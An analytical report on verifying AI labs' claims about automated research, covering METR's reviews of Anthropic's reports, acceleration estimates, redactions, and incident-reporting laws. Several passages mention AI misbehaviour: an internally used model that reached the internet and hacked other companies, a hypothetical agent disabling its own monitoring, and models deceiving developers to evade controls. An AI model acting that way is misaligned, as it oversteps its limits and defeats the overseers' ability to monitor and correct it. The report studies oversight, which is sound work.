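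The FDA used Mini-Sentinel early on to study dabigatran, a blood thinner it had approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. Soon after the approval, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they may have been much less likely to report it than bleeding from a new drug. In 2012 the FDA compared new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Two years later it published a larger study of Medicare patients, with a more careful method, which found fewer bleeds in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and intestines. The 2012 result had correctly indicated that the reports were misleading, but it oversimplified the difference in risk between the drugs.

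Insurance records are kept for billing, so they often leave out risk factors such as smoking. Patients also disappear from the data when they change insurers. Doctors may give one of two drugs to sicker patients, who would have done worse on either. The records are even less useful for devices, because a hospital's bill usually shows that a patient received a hip implant but not which model.

That gap is one reason researchers have called for better device surveillance. Resnic and Majithia (2017) doubted the effectiveness of the studies that the FDA requires after approval, and wanted to move money from them to national registries that analysts would search continually for problems. A March 2025 editorial in *The BMJ*, published alongside Everhart and colleagues' study of late reports, made a similar case. As quoted by BMJ Group, it described MAUDE as a useful addition to active surveillance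 but called support for surveillance based on routine health records "essential". The argument is strong, because faster reporting would still leave regulators dependent on what manufacturers choose to send. But someone has to record the device's model for every patient, and registries differ in how they collect and audit their data.

A regulator could apply Sentinel's method to AI labs by sending each lab the same program to run on its agents' logs. However, each lab would be searching its own records for evidence about itself, whereas the insurers in Sentinel have no particular stake in whether dabigatran looks safe.

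### Testing the models that labs release

Automated AI research has no equivalent of a joint registry, but outsiders can gather some evidence without a lab's permission. The most developed evidence comes from testing models after their release. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

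*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's tests of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the time horizon had been doubling every four months and that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some of these tasks test the judgement that research needs. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, though newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results would give outsiders good grounds to doubt a lab's claim that one of these public models could replace its researchers.

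The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time could hide a change in the pace of progress.

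The tests may also exaggerate how useful the models are inside a lab. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from public benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and the companies reported the internal figures themselves, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the gap is real.

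Public scores can show whether released models are improving faster, but the answer depends heavily on the baseline period. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose by about 2.8 points between June and October 2025, by 5.9 over the next four months and by 6.3 between February and June 2026. Progress in the last period was more than twice as fast as in the first, but hardly faster than in the second. The scores also have margins of error of roughly two to three points, about as large as the first rise.

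None of this covers models that a lab uses only internally. If a lab has an unreleased model six months ahead of its best public one, and time horizons double every four months, the unreleased model could do tasks nearly three times as long, and no test of public models would reveal it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026, but only because the companies gave it access. Hip manufacturers don't have this control over evidence of failures, because a patient whose implant fails can go to any hospital.

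### Chips, electricity and staff

Sales of chips and cloud computing could show how quickly a lab's resources are growing. If a lab's models improved twice as fast while its computing power quadrupled, outsiders would have less reason to think that automated research was responsible. But suppliers' accounts seldom show exactly what each customer bought, and some suppliers are not independent of the labs, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Even a complete list of purchases would not show how much of the computing went to research rather than serving customers.

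Electricity use is harder to hide because large data centres need grid connections and permits, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 50,000 chips. An outsider could use this estimate to reject a claim that the site was much smaller. But the site might draw about the same power whether the chips were used to train a model, answer customers' questions or run research agents.

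Job advertisements and staff profiles could confirm that a lab had stopped hiring for some kind of work. But they would be weak evidence of automation, because a lab whose agents do more of the research might need fewer people, or might hire more since each person can now get more done.

Outside surveys of staff could ask about things that purchases and electricity meters cannot show, such as whether researchers read the code they approve. Kwazneski's survey of surgeons similarly revealed stapler failures missing from MAUDE. But confidentiality agreements may discourage people from answering, and those who answer may be unusually worried or enthusiastic. They may also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Timing their work instead has become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once,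 so the time each task takes is a weaker measure of how much they get done. Still, a survey might be the only one of these sources to reveal a powerful model that a lab had never released, if an employee was willing to mention it.

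## METR's checks of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has shown METR far more than an outsider could learn from chip sales or job advertisements. In 2026 METR reviewed two of the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. METR also spent eleven weeks estimating how much faster those models were improving.

### A small survey in the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of staff about how they used Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that Anthropic had not shown it. Judging from the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

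METR thought the survey had too few respondents. If Anthropic asked 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher and none said yes, as many as 18% of all staff might still think so, because a sample of 15 would include none of that 18% about one time in twenty. METR also thought the questions did not allow detailed enough answers. It criticised how Anthropic had framed them and cited its own research on how poorly people judge AI's effect on their work.

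METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the model could not automate research, so an extra "no" presumably supported this argument. The effect was probably small. In the example above, removing one of the 15 answers would raise the upper limit only from 18% to 19%. But a reader of the published summary could hardly have found the mistake without the non-public material that METR had for comparison.

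Even with a better survey, Anthropic's argument would still have had a gap. It focused on whether a model could automate research completely, but METR pointed out that research could speed up a great deal before then.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence because people outside Anthropic could use the model. It would be almost no evidence if only Anthropic's staff had access.

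METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It dropped the complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence but still recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers. Anthropic could correct a miscounted answer quickly, but gathering better evidence would have required new research.

### Public and private versions of the August report

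Anthropic published its next risk report, 186 pages long, on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for readers interested in cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Its best tests of research tasks had saturated: models now scored too high for the tests to rule much out.

How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had therefore become a more important question. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors.

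METR had also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

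The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twofold acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for what the policy calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

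The estimate of 1.97 is only 0.03 below the threshold of two, and its uncertainty is much larger than that. If its standard error were 0.3, for example, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was two or more. Anthropic believed its central estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not enough to dismiss it. METR could therefore agree that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low and still find it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

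Anthropic may sincerely have thought the most likely figure was just under two, so its public statement was not necessarily false. But the statement gave readers the best guess without the uncertainty, on the one question where the uncertainty could change the answer. Similarly, the VIGOR article gave doctors correct heart attack rates but did not mention the unequal cutoff dates.

Readers had only the public wording for twelve weeks, until METR published its review on 5 November. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's own oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic had changed its public position. Cotra quotes its filing for a stock market listing, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. From reading METR's work, she thought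 it already had.

### The terms of the autumn assessment

METR did its own assessment between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or roughly six months' work for one person. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list that includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

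Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself, and Anthropic did not offer. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

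METR took no money from Anthropic for the work. It relies on donations, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication.

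These terms protect METR from the most obvious financial pressure, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An FDA inspector who criticises a drug company does not risk losing access, because the company cannot choose another regulator.

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some lab staff. Gyges thought that the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. One member of the team for the autumn assessment had been discussing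 a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the same conflict.

Gyges is right about authority, but it is harder to tell whether the ties softened METR's judgement. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the spring and contradicted the company's public position on a safety threshold in November. Those findings are better evidence of independence than the headline estimate of rapid acceleration, which supported the argument Anthropic's chief executive was already making that AI was progressing too fast.

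### How METR measured acceleration

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate concerns "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. For unreleased models, a useful date was the day most Anthropic employees got access.

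| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions needed to turn benchmark results into a single scale. Suppose three models released a year apart solve 50, 60 and 75 of the 100 tasks on a test. If each task is harder than the last by the same amount, the second year's progress is 1.5 times the first year's. If the 15 newly solved tasks are all about equally hard, there may be no acceleration. If the tasks get steeply harder, the acceleration is greater than 1.5. Assumptions of this kind moved METR's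 estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

The figure of 1.4 has several possible explanations. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the later rise was only the scores catching up with the models' abilities. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. METR also thought Anthropic might have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration.

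Mowshowitz reports that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. The internal scores also made it much less likely that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, which a reader could have argued from the public models alone. Even the best outside analysts would have missed this if they had only public benchmarks.

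According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The doubling METR found was therefore probably not a result of its expectations.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It found other causes harder to rule out and thought they had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

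Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply one another, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Because 1.7 is below two, whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may depend on how strictly the company applies the condition that AI be the cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Ruling out computing power for training does not rule out the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli borrowed a model from Greenblatt in which software progress depends on both research labour and this experimental computing:

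software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If AI made research labour four times as productive and nothing else changed, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If the lab also quadrupled its computing for experiments, progress would be four times as fast, but it would be a mistake to credit AI with the whole increase. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half.

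If the share were exactly half, the same calculation would give about 1.4 instead of 1.7. But AI may also deserve some credit for the extra computing, if the lab provided it only because AI had made the researchers more productive. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, and METR's public figure of 80% does not settle it because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

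METR did not find that AI was running the research by itself. Without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon be able to.

### Why staff felt twelve times faster

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to estimate that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, which seems right because developers in its 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

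Even an accurate answer would not measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, since faster staff still have to wait for their experiments to run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. Cotra worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress to see how much faster the researchers would have to be:

1. Models improve because labs use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better algorithms have to arrive more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
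2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments stays the same, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. After several months of faster progress, each new improvement takes more work, so the necessary speedup rises to perhaps ten times.

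Cotra considers the result very uncertain but notes that it is close to the twelve times that staff reported. The match is interesting but not strong confirmation, since different assumptions could easily have produced five or twenty times. Tadepalli's objection also applies here, because extra computing power for experiments would reduce the speedup that the researchers needed.

Still, the October figures cast some doubt on Anthropic's earlier reasoning. Its spring estimates implied that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast to double progress. If progress really had doubled by October, largely because of AI, and staff were only 12 times as fast, then Anthropic had overestimated the speedup needed, which made its safety threshold seem further away than it was.

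Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer how fast staff worked from the amount of code they produced instead of asking them. Kwa calculated from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which Anthropic itself doubted. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the analysis.

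### What Anthropic redacted

METR said at the top of its assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

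Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made the same argument on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to tell by how much. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

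The explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of which techniques had improved Anthropic's models would be valuable to a competitor. If it helped every lab speed up, it might also increase the danger METR was trying to assess. But commercially sensitive evidence can also be embarrassing, and readers who cannot see it cannot tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

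That reliance matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another team with the same data might have reached a different figure, and the METR team itself was not unanimous.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important finding for the future, but it is also the one readers can check least, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can at least use the published index to argue about the past, but they can only accept or ignore METR's view on bottlenecks.

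Many readers accepted it. Lifland and colleagues, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, published new predictions five days after METR's report. They had not expected AI to be speeding up progress so much. All of them now thought an AI able to replace a lab's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless labs deliberately slowed down. Before METR's report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

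Cotra had warned about this kind of reliance in September. She argued that the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods for an evaluator to apply. An accountant can give a useful opinion on private books because accountants largely agree on how to read them. Without such agreement, researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, as Tadepalli did with the few numbers available on AI's share.

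Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress should see the full version. Legislators could then question METR's reasoning without publishing anything that would help a competitor, though they would need staff who could understand it.

### What METR could and could not check

In the spring, METR found a plain factual error in the survey results. In its review of the August report, it found that the public summary was more definite than the private one, which is less clearly an error. In both cases METR could compare what Anthropic published with a fuller record, so these two are the clearest accuracy checks of the three.

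The autumn assessment was a weaker check on accuracy because METR used Anthropic's data for its own estimate. METR could recalculate the trend with different assumptions, much as an FDA statistician reanalyses a company's trial data. But it did not run the unreleased models, so it could not confirm their benchmark scores by retesting. If Anthropic had scored a model too generously, METR's calculation would have included the mistake. The interviews offered some protection, since researchers who used the models every day might have mentioned a score that seemed wrong.

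METR had less opportunity to check whether Anthropic's reports were complete. It looked beyond Anthropic's public account by asking for the scores of unreleased models, and it would have been difficult to hide a model that most of the company was using. But Anthropic could refuse requests, and 15 interviews cannot cover everything in a large research organisation. The assessment also concerned the pace of progress, so readers cannot use it to judge whether Claude led 26% of the research in August, as Anthropic stated in its automation index, or whether the company's count of blocked agent actions was complete.

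METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion, so METR could not confirm the split that Anthropic had published for one week of July.

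## What current and proposed laws require labs to report

Anthropic could drop METR's check of its computing power midway because no law required it to allow the check. Labs do have some legal duties to report on the AI they use internally. California's have applied since January 2026, New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the EU's rules in August 2026. These duties concern catastrophic risks and serious incidents, and a lab could probably comply with all of them without stating how much of its research is automated.

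### Three sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only if the company's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's wording, including both thresholds.

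The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how to meet them. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But as CSET explains, regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act.

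| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies offering the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Regular reports | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Same | A report on each model before it goes on the market |
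| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who reads the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, a report on each released model, and yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 | Same, with incident data from 2028 | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
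| Who can verify | No auditor or inspector | No auditor or inspector | The Commission, which can demand information and access to models |
| Maximum penalty for a false report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one false report is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. California's SB 53 also requires smaller developers to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

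### Models that stay inside the lab

Both state laws require a company to publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. A lab could therefore use a model for a year to design its successors without publishing a report on it.

California law requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A lab whose agents design most of its experiments could meet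 this requirement with a summary that rates the risk as low and doesn't mention the agents' share of the work.

The summaries are due every three months. California lets a lab set a different schedule on its own if the schedule is reasonable, but New York's office has to agree to any other schedule.

The EU code also ties its main report to release. Before placing a model on the market, a company following the code sends the AI Office a report on the model's characteristics and on how the company assessed and reduced the risks (ALLAI, 2025). The AI Act's preamble suggests that the Act does not cover a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A lab might claim this exemption for its research agents, but the Commission could reasonably answer that a model which builds the next commercial model is essential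 to that product.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only this fourth kind would normally cover an agent that misbehaves during research without hurting anyone.

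The definition leaves out some alarming events. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) discuss a model that OpenAI was using internally. The model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Fist and colleagues conclude that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Hacking into another company's systems doesn't necessarily injure anyone or involve deceiving the model's developer. The FDA's device rule is broader in this respect, since manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence could hurt someone.

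The two states also start the deadline differently. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose that on 3 March an engineer reads a log showing an agent disabling its own monitoring, and on 20 April a company committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident. In California, the lab could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 April and had until 5 May to report it. In New York, the report would probably have been due on 6 March. If a monitoring system had flagged the log but no one had read it, the deadline might not have started in either state.

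Companies that follow the EU code have to do more after an incident. They must report the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, among other things (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also check news stories, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models, and give outsiders a way to report them. Using these outside sources is a sensible protection against underreporting when a released model causes harm, but journalists are unlikely to hear about an agent that sabotaged an experiment inside a lab.

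### Checking the reports

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring independent audits but dropped the idea. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The enacted law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors and, when they release a model, to report the extent of outsiders' involvement. New York's final law also omits audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

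*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government to verify their claims. So far, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it has no power under the law to inspect a lab's logs for incidents the lab left out. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and get enough information about serious incidents.

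SB 53's rule on redactions may help a later investigation. When a company redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could then compare the two versions in a lawsuit. But the rule would not cover what Anthropic removed from METR's autumn assessment, because METR published that document and no law required it.

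SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A false figure for the share of research that Claude leads might escape the ban because it is not, on its face, a statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research is closer to what the law covers, since the company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and Anthropic's central estimate was just below a doubling. A prosecutor would have to argue that leaving out the uncertainty in that estimate was unreasonable.

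### Employees who know the report is wrong

California protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include the people who run a lab's monitoring systems. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the lab's decision to punish them, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

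A large lab must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. The engineer at EndoVascular Technologies who emailed a superior had no comparable reporting process.

Whistleblower protections still have large gaps. SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes a concern to METR or a newspaper, and it offers no reward for reporting. A research engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report legal violations. If a lab exaggerates its automation figures without breaking any law, an employee who exposes this may have no protection. New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState.

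### Federal law and the missing duty

A federal law could override SB 53, but Congress does not appear to have passed one that does. Stanton (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled. President Trump's executive orders cannot repeal state laws, though his administration can challenge them in court.

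New York and California can each let labs follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California might not receive any directly.

No American law requires labs to tell the public in any detail how much automated research they do. Fist and colleagues found that state and federal laws require companies to disclose very little about their automation of research or the abilities that make it possible. In January 2024, the federal government used the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence, to collect information privately from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

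The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the duty applies only if the model does this "when unprompted". Anthropic's engineers routinely ask Claude to do research, so a lab could argue that even extensive automation did not have to be reported.

New York may be able to act sooner, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office might require figures on automated research without waiting for the legislature, although a lab could argue that such a rule did not serve the law's purpose. Large labs will pay for the office in shares that the department sets, so it will not depend entirely on the state budget.

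### Securities law and the Federal Trade Commission

Anthropic's plan to list its shares brings some of its claims under the Securities Act of 1933. Infobae reported in October 2026 that the company said in its securities filing that Claude accounted for over 90% of its code contributions in September. Under the Act, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

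The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation. Unlike SB 53, this risk gives people outside the research teams a reason to ask where the 90% came from.

Securities law also encourages companies to warn investors about risks, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it disclosed. This may be one reason Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold, after a more reassuring report in August. Its models had also had time to improve since that report.

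But investors and safety researchers want to know different things. A court will ask whether a reasonable investor would have considered the false statement important, and damages depend on how much money investors lost because of it. Suppose Claude had written 75% of the code rather than the reported 90%. Shareholders might recover nothing if the share price didn't fall when the truth came out. A company can also usually drop the figure from its next filing, as long as leaving it out doesn't make its other statements misleading.

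The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, whether or not they are publicly traded. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. If a lab advertised an agent that could do a researcher's job unaided, and its own records showed constant human intervention, the FTC would have a fairly straightforward case. A report to policymakers about internal research would be harder to treat as a claim about a product. The FTC usually responds to a first violation by ordering the company to stop, and the company faces fines only if it breaks the order.

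The FTC's power to demand information may be more useful than its power to punish. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It can also order companies to answer written questions about their business practices without suspecting them of breaking the law, so it could ask every large lab the same questions about automated research and compare the answers. But the agency can keep what it learns confidential, and a new administration could lose interest in asking.

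### Proposals for new duties

Fist and colleagues want labs to voluntarily publish figures including the computing power used for AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, how often people review each type of task, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. They recommend legal mandates only for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

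This caution is understandable, because a legislature could easily choose a bad measure. The share of work that AI "leads" depends so much on the cutoff and the weights that a legal definition might be out of date within a year. But a lab that reports voluntarily can stop when the figures become embarrassing, and Fist and colleagues rely mainly on employees and industry bodies to press labs to keep reporting. OpenAI has gone further and supports mandatory public tracking.

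Fist and colleagues favour the FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions, which would apply a system similar to California's nationwide. The bill, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

In June, Anthropic proposed its own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for regular public risk reports and at least one independent evaluator to review them. According to The Decoder, labs would publish the reports at least every six months, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the lab, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for several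 dangers, including automated research.

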